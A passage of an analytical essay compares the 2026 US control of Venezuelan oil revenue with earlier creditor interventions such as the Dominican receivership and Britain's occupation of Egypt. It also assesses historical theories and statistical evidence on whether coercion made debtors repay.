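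Creditors were a real threat to the oil money because sovereign immunity had weakened since the nineteenth century. A 1976 American law lets bondholders sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, and a creditor who wins can generally seize property that the state uses for commercial activity in the United States. The order appears to have been written with that law in mind, since it declares that the oil money has no commercial use in the United States and that Venezuela has not waived its immunity. In November 2025 a judge in Delaware approved the sale of the parent company of Citgo, Venezuela's American oil refiner, to pay some of the country's creditors.

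President George W. Bush gave Iraq's oil revenue similar protection after the invasion of 2003. The Security Council told all UN members to shield the money, and an international board monitored the account. In 2004 the main creditor governments agreed to cancel 80 per cent of what Iraq owed them. The Venezuelan account depends on an American order and on agreements with a government that took office after an American raid.

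### From oil sale to release

The money passes through four stages:

1. **Sale.** Buyers must pass American checks for compliance with sanctions and money-laundering rules. About twenty companies paid into the main account in the first nine months of 2026, and about 99 per cent of their money was for oil.
2. **Account.** The first $500 million or so went to the Qatar National Bank. In late January the United States switched to an account controlled by its own Treasury, as the Dominican Republic Post's *US releases report on $12bn from Venezuelan oil, mineral resources* (2026) explains.
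3. **Approval.** Venezuelan officials ask for money, and the State Department decides. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in January that Venezuela had agreed to submit a budget request every month.
4. **Release.** Most of the dollars go to Venezuelan commercial banks, which sell them to businesses and individuals for bolivars. These sales take bolivars out of circulation and support the currency's value.

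The State Department published KPMG's accounts of the Venezuelan oil proceeds on 12 November. *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, puts receipts at $12.26 billion between 3 January and 30 September. Almost 99 per cent had gone back to Venezuela, and $168.6 million remained.

Only $133 million, about 1 per cent of the money released, paid directly for goods and services that the Venezuelan government needed. This included nearly $24 million for dialysis and coal-mining equipment and $5 million for a Miami law firm. Another $8.7 million settled a debt to the Pan-American Health Organization for vaccines, so Washington approved payment to at least one creditor. According to Jornal de Brasília's *EUA entrega à Venezuela US$ 12 bilhões por venda de recursos naturais* (2026), 35.75 per cent of the money released went on food and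 consumer goods, 23 per cent on administrative services, 12.5 per cent on agriculture and 5.68 per cent on health.

### Disputes over disclosure

For ten months the public had only scattered figures. In June, Roxanna Vigil, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, complained that the administration had not disclosed how much oil it had sold or where the money had gone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*, she noted that a State Department witness told Congress in April that about $3 billion had been released but did not know how much was left. She also warned that the money could entrench a corrupt government, since Maduro's former allies still ran the country.

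KPMG's figures address part of this criticism, but the State Department removed the buyers' names, so outsiders cannot check whether each buyer paid a fair price. The 99 per cent figure shows that the United States kept little of the money in the account, but it does not show which Venezuelans obtained the dollars or whether they had political connections.

KPMG's total is also hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Vigil, using tanker-tracking data, valued the oil exported under American control at $8 billion for January to April, including $3.7 billion in April. If all $8 billion had reached the accounts, they would have received only about $4.3 billion over the next five months, or less than $0.9 billion a month. Late payments, larger discounts or oil that foreign partners sold for themselves could explain the gap, but the published figures do not show which.

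### The American stake in Venezuelan oil

In late August Trump announced another deal that gave the US government a direct interest in Venezuelan oil. Rodríguez's government granted North American Blue Energy Partners, a private company, 100-year rights to 17 fields with about 65 billion barrels of proven reserves. Binkley (2026), in *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal*, puts these reserves at roughly a fifth of the country's total and reports that the company promised to invest $100 billion.

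The Pentagon received a 35 per cent stake in the company's parent. Xinhua's *U.S. releases details of its oil deal with Venezuela* (2026) adds that the State Department may buy 20 per cent of the output at production cost and has the right of first refusal on the rest. If a barrel costs $30 to produce and sells for $80, the United States gains $50 on each barrel it buys at cost.

Many international lawyers regard the January raid as a breach of the UN Charter. If they are right, article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could be used to challenge any treaty obtained through the raid. Rodríguez has little reason to bring such a challenge while she depends on Washington for recognition and money. But the oil concessions have a century to run, and a later government might challenge them, much as Juárez refused to pay Maximilian's loans.

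### Is it a customs receivership?

Within days of the raid, Stuenkel and Feinberg compared the American plan to the early receiverships. The table compares the Venezuelan account with the best-documented of these, the Dominican receivership under the 1907 treaty.

| | Dominican Republic, 1907 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | American executive order and agreements with an acting government |
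| Revenue controlled | Customs duties | Proceeds of oil and minerals |
| Who received it | An American receiver with staff in the ports | A US Treasury account, paid by about twenty buyers |
| First claim | Bondholders, $100,000 a month | None for bondholders, and creditors cannot seize the money |
| Spending of the rest | Dominican government decided | State Department must approve |
| New borrowing | Needed American consent | Not covered by the order |
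| End | Repayment of the bonds | No fixed date, but the president must renew the emergency each year |

The main difference between the two arrangements is that the Dominican receiver existed to pay creditors, while the Venezuelan account shields money from them. Control over Venezuela's spending is also tighter than it was in the Dominican Republic before the occupation of 1916, and closer to the power of the American financial adviser in Haiti.

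Oil also makes control easier. The Dominican receiver needed gunboats and a frontier guard to stop smuggling by many small importers. Venezuela's oil leaves in large tankers and goes to a few buyers who need access to American banks, so the United States can collect the money without running any ports. It has less control over the money once Venezuelan banks have sold the dollars.

The early receiverships generally failed to raise revenue, but Vigil estimates that Venezuelan oil exports rose from about 380,000 barrels a day in January to 1.1 million in April. The increase is weak evidence of better management, because the United States had just blockaded tankers and then relaxed its sanctions.

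### The debt restructuring

Venezuela and its state oil company, PDVSA, have been in default since 2017. In a plan dated 24 November 2026, the government put their combined debt at $237.5 billion, about 242 per cent of the country's yearly output, and proposed to restructure it all together, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Plans Debt Restructuring as Burden Reaches $237.5 Billion* (2026). The American-controlled accounts would take in about $16 billion a year at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Interest of 5 per cent on the whole debt would take up almost three-quarters of that.

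Venezuela's bondholders have organised, as their predecessors did in London. La República's *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela crece hasta alcanzar los US$22.000 millones* (2026) reported that one group held claims of $22 billion by October. This is only about 9 per cent of the total, and a settlement must also cover suppliers, foreign governments and companies whose property Venezuela took.

China has the most awkward claim. *In Venezuela, China's oil-for-loan deals* (Ji, 2026) cites estimates that China lent more than $60 billion to the governments of Maduro and his predecessor, Hugo Chávez. Venezuela has repaid much of this, but how much it still owes is uncertain. Chinese buyers usually paid for Venezuelan oil through an account at a Chinese state bank, which deducted the loan payments before passing on the rest. This gave China a pledged revenue without having to control a customs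 house or send a warship. Now that the oil money goes to the US Treasury, Chinese lenders have lost that security and must seek payment alongside other creditors.

Ji also cites a Financial Times report that the US government, not the IMF, would manage the recovery plan. Specialists quoted in Salmerón's *Al margen del FMI y a contrarreloj* warn that a quick deal without the IMF's backing would lack credibility and lead to a second restructuring. Their concern is reasonable because creditors want an independent estimate of what Venezuela can pay, and the United States now has its own stake in the country's oil.

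At the start of December, Rodríguez told parliament that she wanted an "amicable" agreement with creditors and would not sell national assets to pay the debt, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026). She had not yet reached one. While Executive Order 14373 remains in force, she will also need the State Department's approval to pay creditors from the oil account.

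## Did bondholders drive imperial intervention?

France did not give debt as its reason for invading Tunisia in 1881, nor did Britain when it invaded Egypt in 1882. Critics replied that both governments were serving investors. Historians still disagree, mostly about Egypt. Bondholders plainly gained from some interventions, but a government can benefit investors while acting for other reasons. It is hard to know what ministers would have done if nobody at home had owned the debt.

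### Hobson and Lenin

In *Imperialism* (1902), the English economist J. A. Hobson argued that investors were the most important of the groups that profited from imperial expansion, at great expense to British taxpayers. The others included arms makers, shipowners and exporters. He estimated that in 1899 Britain earned about £18 million from external trade and £90 million to £100 million from investments abroad. In his view, investors lent on terms that already allowed for political risk, then wanted their government to reduce that risk.

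According to Trescott's *Hobson Critiques Imperialism* (2023), Hobson blamed imperialism on unequal incomes and excessive saving in Britain. He argued that the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home, so they sent the surplus abroad and pressed for expansion to protect it. He believed reform could end this, because better-paid workers would buy more and make investment at home profitable again.

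Hobson distinguished investors from financiers, who issued and traded securities. Investors want their interest paid, while financiers earn money from each new loan and from swings in prices. A crisis that ruins bondholders can therefore enrich financiers. Hobson spoiled this useful distinction with an antisemitic claim that men of a "single and peculiar race" controlled most of European finance. He also thought no European state could fight a great war against the Rothschilds' wishes, but the London Rothschilds opposed war in 1914 and could not prevent it.

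The Russian revolutionary Lenin (1916) drew on Hobson but proposed a different mechanism. In *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, he argued that monopoly had replaced free competition, and the export of capital had replaced the export of goods as capitalism's typical activity. Big banks had merged with big industrial firms to form what the economist Rudolf Hilferding called finance capital. These monopolies competed for markets, raw materials and borrowers. Once the great powers had divided the world, they could expand only at one another's expense. Lenin thought reform could not stop this, because monopoly grew out of capitalism itself.

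Lenin's theory fits Egypt badly because he put the turning point at the start of the twentieth century, almost twenty years after the British occupation. Hopkins (1988), in *British Imperialism*, adds that British banks had very limited connections with industry before 1914.

Hobson's theory has a different weakness. Much British capital went to places Britain had no intention of conquering, including £120 million in American railways by his own figures for 1893. He also quoted the Italian economist Achille Loria's claim that France tried to conquer Mexico solely to guarantee the interest owed to its citizens. But their claims were small compared with Napoleon III's ambitions there.

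### Governments that used investors

The American economist Herbert Feis argued in *Europe, the World's Banker* (1930) that governments often used investors for diplomatic purposes. The French government could keep a foreign loan off the Paris stock exchange, and it encouraged French savers to lend to Russia, its ally. In 1887 the German chancellor, Bismarck, stopped the central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, which helped push Russia towards French lenders.

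Morocco, which became a French protectorate in 1912, is a disputed example. A. J. P. Taylor's essay *Economic Imperialism* argues that France forced its financiers to invest there to prepare for political control, and that they knew they would lose their money. Lenin, however, cited a profit for the banks of 18.75 per cent, or nearly 12 million francs, on the Moroccan loan of 1904. Hobson's distinction between financiers and investors could reconcile the two claims, because a bank takes its profit when it sells the bonds, and whoever buys them bears the later losses.

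British ministers had less control over lending and, according to Desmond Platt, little wish to help lenders. In *Finance, Trade, and Politics in British Foreign Policy* (1968), he found that the Foreign Office generally left bondholders to bear their losses and made exceptions mainly for political reasons. The official papers he used are good evidence that officials turned bondholders away in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence of why they made exceptions, because they had reason to record respectable motives.

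### Rival explanations of the occupation of Egypt

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher made Egypt their main case against economic theories of empire in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). They argued that Britain preferred influence without annexation throughout the nineteenth century and took territory when local governments broke down. In Egypt, an army revolt threatened the Suez route to India, and Gladstone's government reluctantly sent troops. They extended the argument beyond Egypt, saying in a passage quoted on The Victorian Web that fear of a general Ottoman collapse did more than anything else to set off the partition of Africa.

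Hopkins rejected this account in *The Victorians and Africa* (1986). He argued that Britain had important and growing interests in Egypt, which both Conservative and Liberal governments had upheld since Egypt's bankruptcy in 1876. He concluded that the causes of the occupation lay more in Britain than in Egyptian disorder.

Hopkins and Peter Cain developed this into a theory of "gentlemanly capitalism". London's bankers and merchants mixed socially with ministers in a way that northern manufacturers did not. Ministers consulted them openly and shared their idea of sound government, so they had no need to conspire.

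The main accounts lead to different expectations about 1882:

| Account | Why Britain would intervene | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| Hobson | Investors and financiers used the state | Bondholders' income was at risk, and their interests decided policy |
| Lenin | Monopolies needed territory | Merged banks and industrial firms wanted control of Egypt |
| Robinson and Gallagher | Local collapse threatened the route to India | The canal was in danger, and ministers acted late and reluctantly |
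| Cain and Hopkins | Ministers treated financial interests as national ones | Both parties defended those interests before the crisis |

### Who owned Egypt's debt?

British investors held more than half of Egypt's public debt in 1873, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, whose account closely follows Cain and Hopkins's argument. Short-term loans later raised the French share temporarily, but many French investors sold their Unified bonds in London after the settlement of 1880. Britain also bought 80 per cent of Egypt's exports in 1880, so it had more at stake than any other country.

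Gladstone also had a personal stake, with 37 per cent of his investments in Egyptian stock in 1882. Colin Matthew, who edited his diaries, identified the holding as Ottoman bonds secured on the tribute Egypt paid to the sultan, so Gladstone's income from them depended on Egypt continuing to pay the tribute.

Gladstone's bond holding is poor evidence of his motives, however, because he was among the ministers resisting intervention. In *Decisions for Empire*, Mulligan (2020) uses previously unused sources to show that Lord Hartington, the secretary for India, and Lord Northbrook, the head of the Admiralty, worked together in June 1882 to overturn the policy of Gladstone and his foreign secretary, Granville.

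Northbrook came from the Baring banking family and was a cousin of Evelyn Baring, the former controller in Cairo. Cain and Hopkins's theory would predict such connections. But Mulligan emphasises the two ministers' shared belief that Egypt mattered to imperial security. They agreed on little else, and soon disagreed over using Indian troops and seeking international support. The Alexandria riot of 11 June helped them by turning Liberal MPs towards intervention.

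### Was the canal in danger?

Concern for the Suez Canal does not explain why the fleet fired on Alexandria, which is about 140 miles west of it. Egyptian forces had not attacked or closed the canal. Ministers did have good reason to care about it. Charles Dilke, a junior minister at the Foreign Office, told the Commons in July that 82 per cent of the trade passing through the canal was British.

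Gladstone played down the Suez Canal's importance in 1877, when he was in opposition. Schölch (1976), in *The ‘Men on the Spot’ and the English Occupation of Egypt*, quotes his reminder that ships could still reach India round the Cape of Good Hope. Wilfrid Blunt, an English supporter of Urabi, later assured him that Egypt was willing to keep Britain's route to India open. Blunt was not neutral, but the Egyptians had little to gain by closing the canal and giving Britain a reason to invade.

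Yıldızeli (2019), in *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*, cites the historians John Galbraith and Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid-Marsot, who called the canal's security the "most palatable explanation" for the Liberal party and the public. Gladstone told the Commons on 24 July that the danger to the canal was only a symptom of disorder inside Egypt. Robinson and Gallagher's case is stronger when put this way, because ministers could fear for the canal's future without expecting an attack that week.

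### Was the debt in danger?

Egypt does not appear to have been in default when the fleet fired. Tunçer's chapter in Pénet and Flores Zendejas dates Egypt's default to 1876 and records no second one in 1882. The constitution of February 1882 also barred the new chamber from discussing the debt, the tribute or the Law of Liquidation. Tunçer nevertheless says violence in Alexandria raised fears that Egypt would suspend the debt settlement again. The danger to investors, like the danger to the canal's users, was therefore a future one.

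Foreign control of the budget was in more immediate danger, because the chamber wanted to vote on part of it. Schölch calls Auckland Colvin, the British controller, the driving force behind Edward Malet, Britain's consul-general. Colvin was also the Egyptian correspondent for a London newspaper, the *Pall Mall Gazette*, so its readers learned about the opponents of foreign control from one of the controllers.

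Malet's own reports were unreliable. On 17 May he told London that the nation was anxious to be rid of a military despotism, but in October, after the British victory, he described Urabi as "the acknowledged leader of the people against armed Christian intervention". Mulligan thinks parliament influenced the final decision more than the press did, so Colvin's influence on official reports may have mattered more than his journalism.

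Ministers seldom mentioned bonds when they defended the invasion. Thomas and Toye (2015), in *Arguing about Intervention*, find that Gladstone's government spoke of better government and regional order, and avoided the language of imperial domination. According to Hansard, the powers agreed at an international conference in June not to act alone in Egypt except in an emergency, such as the need to protect their citizens' lives. This silence is weak evidence against Hobson, since few ministers would have admitted to fighting for bondholders.

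Security concerns seem to have persuaded the cabinet ministers who decided to change course in June 1882. Faulkner writes in *All Sir Garnet*, a recent account of the war, that the issue "could not have been simpler": Egyptian peasants were paying for the bondholders of London and Paris. The peasants had paid heavily, but their suffering does not explain the ministers' decision.

Yet the debt did much to create the crisis that alarmed ministers. It led to the army cuts and brought in the European controllers, whom both the officers and the chamber opposed. Foreign financial control therefore partly caused the collapse that Robinson and Gallagher treat as local. Cain and Hopkins explain this better, although they do not show that ministers would have invaded to protect the bonds alone.

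### Defaults that brought no intervention

Egypt mattered both strategically and financially, so its case cannot show whether bondholders' losses alone would have been enough to bring about intervention. Mitchener and Weidenmier examine 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913 and find that creditor governments used force or took fiscal control after 12 of them, typically where the debtor mattered strategically to one of those governments. In the other 31 cases, investors lost money without that help. But a country can easily be called strategically important once a great power has intervened there, so a fair test would have to measure its importance beforehand.

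Argentina's default in 1890 is hard to reconcile with Hobson's argument. It nearly ruined Barings, one of London's leading banks, so the City had strong reasons to want government help. Hopkins reproduces a cartoon from the period that shows a bondholder behind a screen manipulating Lord Salisbury, the prime minister. But in 1891 Salisbury said publicly that people had pressed his government to put Argentina's finances in order, and that he had no wish to take over the work of Providence.

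Hopkins argues that Argentina and Brazil changed their policies in the 1890s to restore their credit, partly because their ruling elites both admired Britain and respected its power. If so, Britain did not need gunboats there. But this explanation makes the theory of gentlemanly capitalism hard to test, because its supporters can attribute both Britain's invasion of Egypt and its restraint in Argentina to the influence of finance.

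Tunisia poses the opposite problem. It had been paying its bondholders when France invaded, so an unpaid debt was not necessary for intervention either.

### Which investments invite control?

In *International Investment and Colonial Control* (1994), the political scientist Jeffry Frieden argued that mines and plantations are especially likely to lead to colonial rule. They stay in one place, so a hostile government can easily seize them and a foreign army can easily hold them. A factory that depends on its parent company's technology and managers is less useful to whoever seizes it, so its owner has less need of military protection.

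Troops can seize the customs houses pledged to a government bond, though not the bond itself. Frieden also considered when creditors would gain by acting together. If investors in several countries own the same debt, one government's use of force may benefit them all, so their governments have reason to share the cost and control of the intervention. The commissions in Tunisia and Greece fit this reasoning.

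Frieden's argument fits Argentina less well. British companies owned railways there that were as fixed in place as any mine, but Britain would have had to fight a large country to control them, and their owners depended on Argentine farmers and officials for their profits. The ease of seizing an asset therefore has to be weighed against the difficulty of governing the country around it.

Martha Finnemore, another political scientist, thinks theories about costs and interests leave out changing beliefs about when force is legitimate. In *The Purpose of Intervention* (2003), she observes that governments gave up military debt collection in the early twentieth century even though states still defaulted and creditor states still had strong navies. She credits international lawyers, who had gained influence in diplomacy and persuaded governments that arbitration was the proper way to settle such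 claims.

Finnemore's argument helps explain why Britain and Germany, which had just blockaded Venezuela, supported the 1907 convention. But governments changed their conduct more slowly than their stated principles. Britain later threatened Guatemala, and the United States occupied Haiti.

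## Did coercion make debtors pay?

Warships sent for strategic reasons could still make a debtor pay its bondholders, so whether force worked is a separate question from why governments used it. The economists Mitchener and Weidenmier argue that force and foreign control worked, because countries subjected to them stopped defaulting and could borrow more cheaply. The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) argues that debtors paid to protect their reputation with investors, and that creditor governments rarely used force over bonds.

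### How often defaulters faced sanctions

Mitchener and Weidenmier examined 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. A supersanction followed 12 of them, or 28 per cent. After six others, private creditors took over railways or public land without a government's help. Supersanctions covered about 40 per cent of the defaulted debt by value, and private seizures covered about 6 per cent.

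| Kind of supersanction | Countries and starting dates |
|---|---|
| Foreign control of revenue or customs | Tunisia 1870, Egypt 1881, Ottoman Empire 1882, Serbia 1895, Greece 1898, Dominican Republic 1905, Morocco 1905, Liberia 1912 |
| Blockade | Venezuela 1902 |
| Threat of warships or of a customs takeover | Costa Rica 1911, Nicaragua 1912, Guatemala 1913 |

Most of the 12 cases therefore involved foreign control rather than naval attack. The degree of coercion also varied, since the Ottoman sultan negotiated his settlement with bondholders while Venezuela lost its navy.

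*How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, an earlier draft by Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), tested whether default and intervention went together. For each year from 1870 to 1913, it recorded whether each of 78 countries and colonies was in default and whether a great power intervened there. Intervention occurred in 6.2 per cent of all the yearly records but in nearly a third of those in default. The link is probably real, but the test makes it look more certain than it is, because one long default under foreign control counts once for every year it lasted. Civil war could also have led to both default and intervention by emptying the treasury and destroying foreigners' property.

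### Time spent in default

Mitchener and Weidenmier found that the countries in their sample were in default for nearly 47 per cent of the period before their supersanction and almost none of the period after it. In the version published in 2010, they add that the countries' fiscal discipline improved.

Some fall was inevitable, because a country had to default before it could enter the sample. The study also ends in 1913, which leaves little follow-up for Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Liberia and Guatemala, whose supersanctions began between 1911 and 1913. Greece had gone fifteen years without a default by 1913, but it defaulted again in 1932 with its commission still in place.

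Defaulters that escaped coercion are a better test of whether it made debtors pay. The study's own list of defaults includes nine countries that faced neither a supersanction nor a private seizure. Seven of them (Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Mexico, Portugal, Spain and Uruguay) settled and did not default again before 1914. Colombia defaulted repeatedly, and Honduras did not settle until 1927.

The comparison is unfair to supersanctions in one respect, because they were often imposed on worse borrowers. Of the 11 countries that defaulted more than once, nine faced some kind of sanction. The Dominican Republic defaulted four times between 1872 and 1899. It ceded railway assets to private creditors in 1893 but was in default again four years later. After Americans took over its customs in 1905, it settled its debts and paid them for the rest of the period, very probably because of the American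 receivership.

Other private seizures also had disappointing results. Peru's bondholders cancelled its debts in return for its railways for 66 years, two million tons of guano and five million acres of land. But three of the six countries that gave up assets defaulted within a decade of settling, and none of the six later sold much new debt in London. Owning a railway entitled creditors to its fares but gave them no power to stop the government from borrowing too much again.

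"Time in default" also doesn't measure how much creditors gave up. In *Rethinking sovereign default*, Gill criticises classifying governments only by whether they have defaulted, since defaults range from a negotiated delay to outright repudiation. An Ottoman bond with an original interest rate of 5 per cent counts as in good standing after 1881, even though it paid 1 per cent on a smaller principal, because the settlement had changed its terms.

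### Yield spreads

In the best-known result, Mitchener and Weidenmier report that yield spreads fell by about 800 basis points, or 8 percentage points, after a supersanction. They measured the spread as the interest rate on a risky bond minus the rate on the consol, a safe British government bond with no repayment date. Seven countries had suitable bonds trading in London.

Investors' attitude to all risky governments might have improved over the same years. To allow for this, Mitchener and Weidenmier subtracted the spread on the bonds of Chile, which had paid its debts throughout. The table gives their figures in percentage points. The averages are recalculated from the seven rows because the printed averages do not match those rows.

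| Country | Spread before | Spread after | Fall | Fall after subtracting Chile's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 29.15 | 7.69 | 21.46 | 20.56 |
| Venezuela | 16.26 | 2.84 | 13.42 | 12.52 |
| Greece | 16.87 | 7.64 | 9.23 | 8.65 |
| Ottoman Empire | 6.86 | 1.80 | 5.06 | 4.20 |
| Guatemala | 13.72 | 8.87 | 4.85 | 3.47 |
| Egypt | 5.63 | 1.60 | 4.03 | 3.18 |
| Nicaragua | 6.34 | 4.88 | 1.46 | 0.78 |
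| **Average** | **13.55** | **5.05** | **8.50** | **7.62** |

Costa Rica accounts for more than a third of the total fall in spreads, and the median fall is only about 5 points. The comparison with Chile shows that general market sentiment explains little of the total fall. But Chile never defaulted in these years, so the comparison cannot show how far spreads would have fallen if the same countries had settled without coercion.

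Yields would certainly have fallen a good deal after any settlement that restored payment. The study calculates a bond's yield by dividing its coupon by its market price. If a bond with a £5 coupon falls to £20 because the government has stopped paying, its yield is 25 per cent on paper, though its owner receives nothing. Restoring payment raises the price and so lowers the yield.

Mitchener and Weidenmier cite a study by Marc Flandreau and Frédéric Zumer in which default added about 5 percentage points to a country's spread. A year after a settlement, the penalty had shrunk to 0.9 points. Settling thus lowered spreads by about 4 points, which is half of the average fall in the table and most of the median fall. The comparison is rough, since the two studies use different methods and probably share some countries, but it suggests that much of the 800-basis-point fall was the usual effect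 of ending a default.

The dates are also a problem, because the "after" period for the four Latin American countries starts in December 1904, when Roosevelt announced his Corollary. Guatemala did not face a British warship until 1913, so nearly all of its fall in spreads came before its own supersanction. Investors may have expected the United States to act, as the bond-price study of the Corollary also found, but that is evidence about a threat rather than an actual supersanction. Venezuela's figures combine the effects of the blockade and the Corollary.

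### The chance of default implied by new loans

Mitchener and Weidenmier also used the yields on new bonds at issue to estimate how likely investors thought a default was, assuming that investors cared only about their average return.

Suppose an investor puts £100 into a risky bond with a yield of R1 per cent, while a consol yields RUK per cent. Let p be the chance in a given year that the risky bond becomes worthless. The investor earns R1 if the state pays and loses the £100 if it does not. The two investments are equally attractive when:

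R1(1 − p) − 100p = RUK

Collecting the terms in p gives R1 − RUK = p(R1 + 100), and therefore:

p = (R1 − RUK) / (R1 + 100)

If the safe yield is 3 per cent and the risky bond yields 10 per cent, p is 7/110, or 6.4 per cent a year. If the risky yield falls to 5 per cent, p is 2/105, or 1.9 per cent.

The level of p depends heavily on the assumed loss. With the same yields, p would be 11.7 and 3.6 per cent if investors expected to lose half their principal instead of all of it, and 70 and 40 per cent if they expected to lose only the year's interest. The direction of change is more reliable, but it adds little to the evidence from spreads, because p and the spread fall by almost the same proportion in the example (70 and 71 per cent).

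Only five countries supplied the data, because the others sold no new bonds in London that could be compared before and after.

| Country | New bonds, before and after | Yearly chance of total loss before | Yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 12 and 7 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Costa Rica | 2 and 1 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Egypt | 4 and 2 | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Greece | 6 and 5 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Nicaragua | 1 and 2 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

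The average fell from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent, or by 63 per cent. It counts each bond once, so Ottoman loans make up almost half of the "before" group. If each country is counted once instead, the average fell from 4.0 to 1.8 per cent, or by 56 per cent. The later bonds may also include the guaranteed Egyptian and Greek loans, whose low yields mostly reflected trust in the guarantors.

The study finds that only Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire, which gave up fiscal control for many years, borrowed large sums in London afterwards. Greece and the Ottoman Empire still raised less there than before their supersanctions. Greece's borrowing fell from £9.5 million to £3.6 million, and the Ottoman Empire's from £17.6 million to £6.5 million. London was not their only market, however, and the Ottoman government raised far more elsewhere. The finding that these countries regained access to credit is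 well supported, but it's harder to say how much foreign control contributed to their recovery.

### Debt relief and the date of Egypt's control

Foreign control usually came with debt relief, as in the Ottoman Empire in 1881 and Greece in 1898, so a fall in bond spreads after such a settlement has at least two causes.

Egypt allows a partial test, because foreign control came four years before real relief. The study dates the start of British control to 1881, 1882 or 1883 in different places. But Egypt had been under the Caisse since 1876, and under the Dual Control as well for most of that time, so the "before" period includes years of intrusive foreign control. In those years the creditors demanded more than Egypt could pay, and its credit stayed poor. Its bonds rose when the controllers recommended the lower interest rate that became law in 1880. The study lists Egypt's default as ending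 in 1881, a year before British troops landed, so the occupation did not end that default, though it may have prevented another.

Defenders of supersanctions can reply that debt relief and foreign control were parts of one bargain, since Ottoman bondholders might have refused to give up half their claims without a council to collect the rest. This is plausible, and if true, foreign control deserves some of the credit for the relief as well. The evidence would then support relief and control together, but offer little support for coercion alone.

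### Trade

Some economists think governments repay because default would damage their trade. Mitchener and Weidenmier tested this with about 9,700 yearly observations on 322 pairs of countries. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. Because national income figures were scarce, they measured size by area, population and miles of railway.

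Default by itself did not reduce trade. Trade between a defaulter and Britain, the main creditor, was actually higher than the model predicted. Under supersanctions, however, trade fell well below the prediction:

| Supersanction | Estimated fall in trade |
|---|---|
| British control of Egypt | 46% |
| Roosevelt Corollary, Central American trade with the United States | 31% |
| Blockade of Venezuela | 30% |
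| Ottoman Public Debt Administration | 26% |
| Greek financial commission | 16% |

The Venezuelan result is plausible because a blockade is meant to stop trade, but the others are harder to explain. Mitchener and Weidenmier suggest that rulers could no longer borrow to import luxuries, or that stricter customs officers drove merchants to smuggle. They also suggest that creditors were punishing defaulters, but this makes little sense where creditors were repaid from customs duties. Each estimate compares all the years after a certain date with all the years before it, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed. The Ottoman result largely disappears when they use a different statistical method. Arroyo and Maurer's study of the American receiverships found no such fall in trade.

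The general finding that default alone did not cost a country its trade is better supported because it rests on many more cases. It is also evidence against the idea that creditors relied on trade sanctions, and Mitchener and Weidenmier agree with Tomz on this point.

### Tomz's case for reputation

In Tomz's theory, a government repays its debts because it will want to borrow again and investors judge it by its record. They charge a new borrower more because they know little about it, and lower the rate as it builds up a history of payment. A government's standing improves if it pays when investors expected a default, and worsens if it defaults when they expected payment.

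Bond yields fit this account. Tomz found that among 30 governments in 1872, new borrowers and past defaulters paid more than 8 per cent, while those with good repayment records paid about 5.5 per cent. The difference remained after he allowed for their debts and export earnings. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed abroad while still in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia.

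Tomz also used data on military disputes to test whether force explains repayment. Investors lent to countries that their own governments had no chance of coercing, and debtors repaid creditors from militarily strong states no more often than creditors from weak ones. He concludes that creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders. He interprets the blockade of Venezuela as a response to injuries to foreigners and their property.

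Investors lent to strong countries, which is good evidence that they did not need gunboats. Comparing how strong and weak creditor countries were repaid is less persuasive for the nineteenth century, because a government that paid the coupon on a bond usually paid whoever owned it, so a Belgian investor could benefit from a British threat. But governments could sometimes tell their creditors apart. Between the world wars, agents stamped each German bond to show where its owner lived, and Germany paid British bondholders in full but Americans only in part. Military strength can hardly explain that difference.

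Tomz is probably right about why the allies blockaded Venezuela, but whatever their motives, the blockade made Castro promise the bondholders a new arrangement, and Venezuela ended its default within a few years. The invasion of Egypt fits Tomz's argument better, because Egypt had already settled with its bondholders when the British attacked.

Reputation also has weaknesses as an explanation for why debtors paid. Gill notes that borrowing costs seem to stay higher only briefly after a default, and that some politicians do not appear to care about them. Mitchener and Weidenmier object on similar grounds, citing Flandreau and Zumer's conclusion that a penalty of less than one percentage point cost a government less than it saved by defaulting. But that conclusion is based on countries that had already settled with their creditors. A government still in default might get no loan, or only a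 very expensive one, like the Ottoman loan of 1877.

Mexico's history also favours Tomz, since it settled in 1886 to obtain new loans, after a French army had failed to make it pay.

### Cooperation and resistance

Foreign control worked better in some countries than in others. Tunçer (2015), in *Resistance vs Cooperation*, compares the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Greece and Serbia, which in 1895 accepted a body to oversee some of its finances. All four regained credit to different degrees, as shown by lower borrowing costs and renewed access to foreign markets. Tunçer looks to each country's political and fiscal institutions to explain the differences.

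Tunçer (2015) treats Egypt as a case of military conquest and the Ottoman Empire as one of cooperation. He emphasises political competition in Serbia and resistance in Greece. Serbia's foreign bondholders had less power than those elsewhere, according to Mitchener and Weidenmier.

In the Ottoman case, *Leveraging Foreign Control* (2020) argues that foreign control restored the government's credit because the government was willing and able to cooperate. Working with the bondholders' council helped the sultan's ministers contain local powerholders. *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation* (2015) adds that, unlike Egypt, the empire never lost its political sovereignty.

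The spreads match this ranking. After control began, Ottoman and Egyptian bonds yielded less than 2 percentage points more than consols, while Greek bonds yielded 7.6 points more. But the Greek figure may be too high. Greece's old bonds paid reduced interest after 1898, so dividing their original coupons by their prices would exaggerate the yield. With only four countries, it's also difficult to separate the effect of cooperation from the effects of wealth, war and debt relief.

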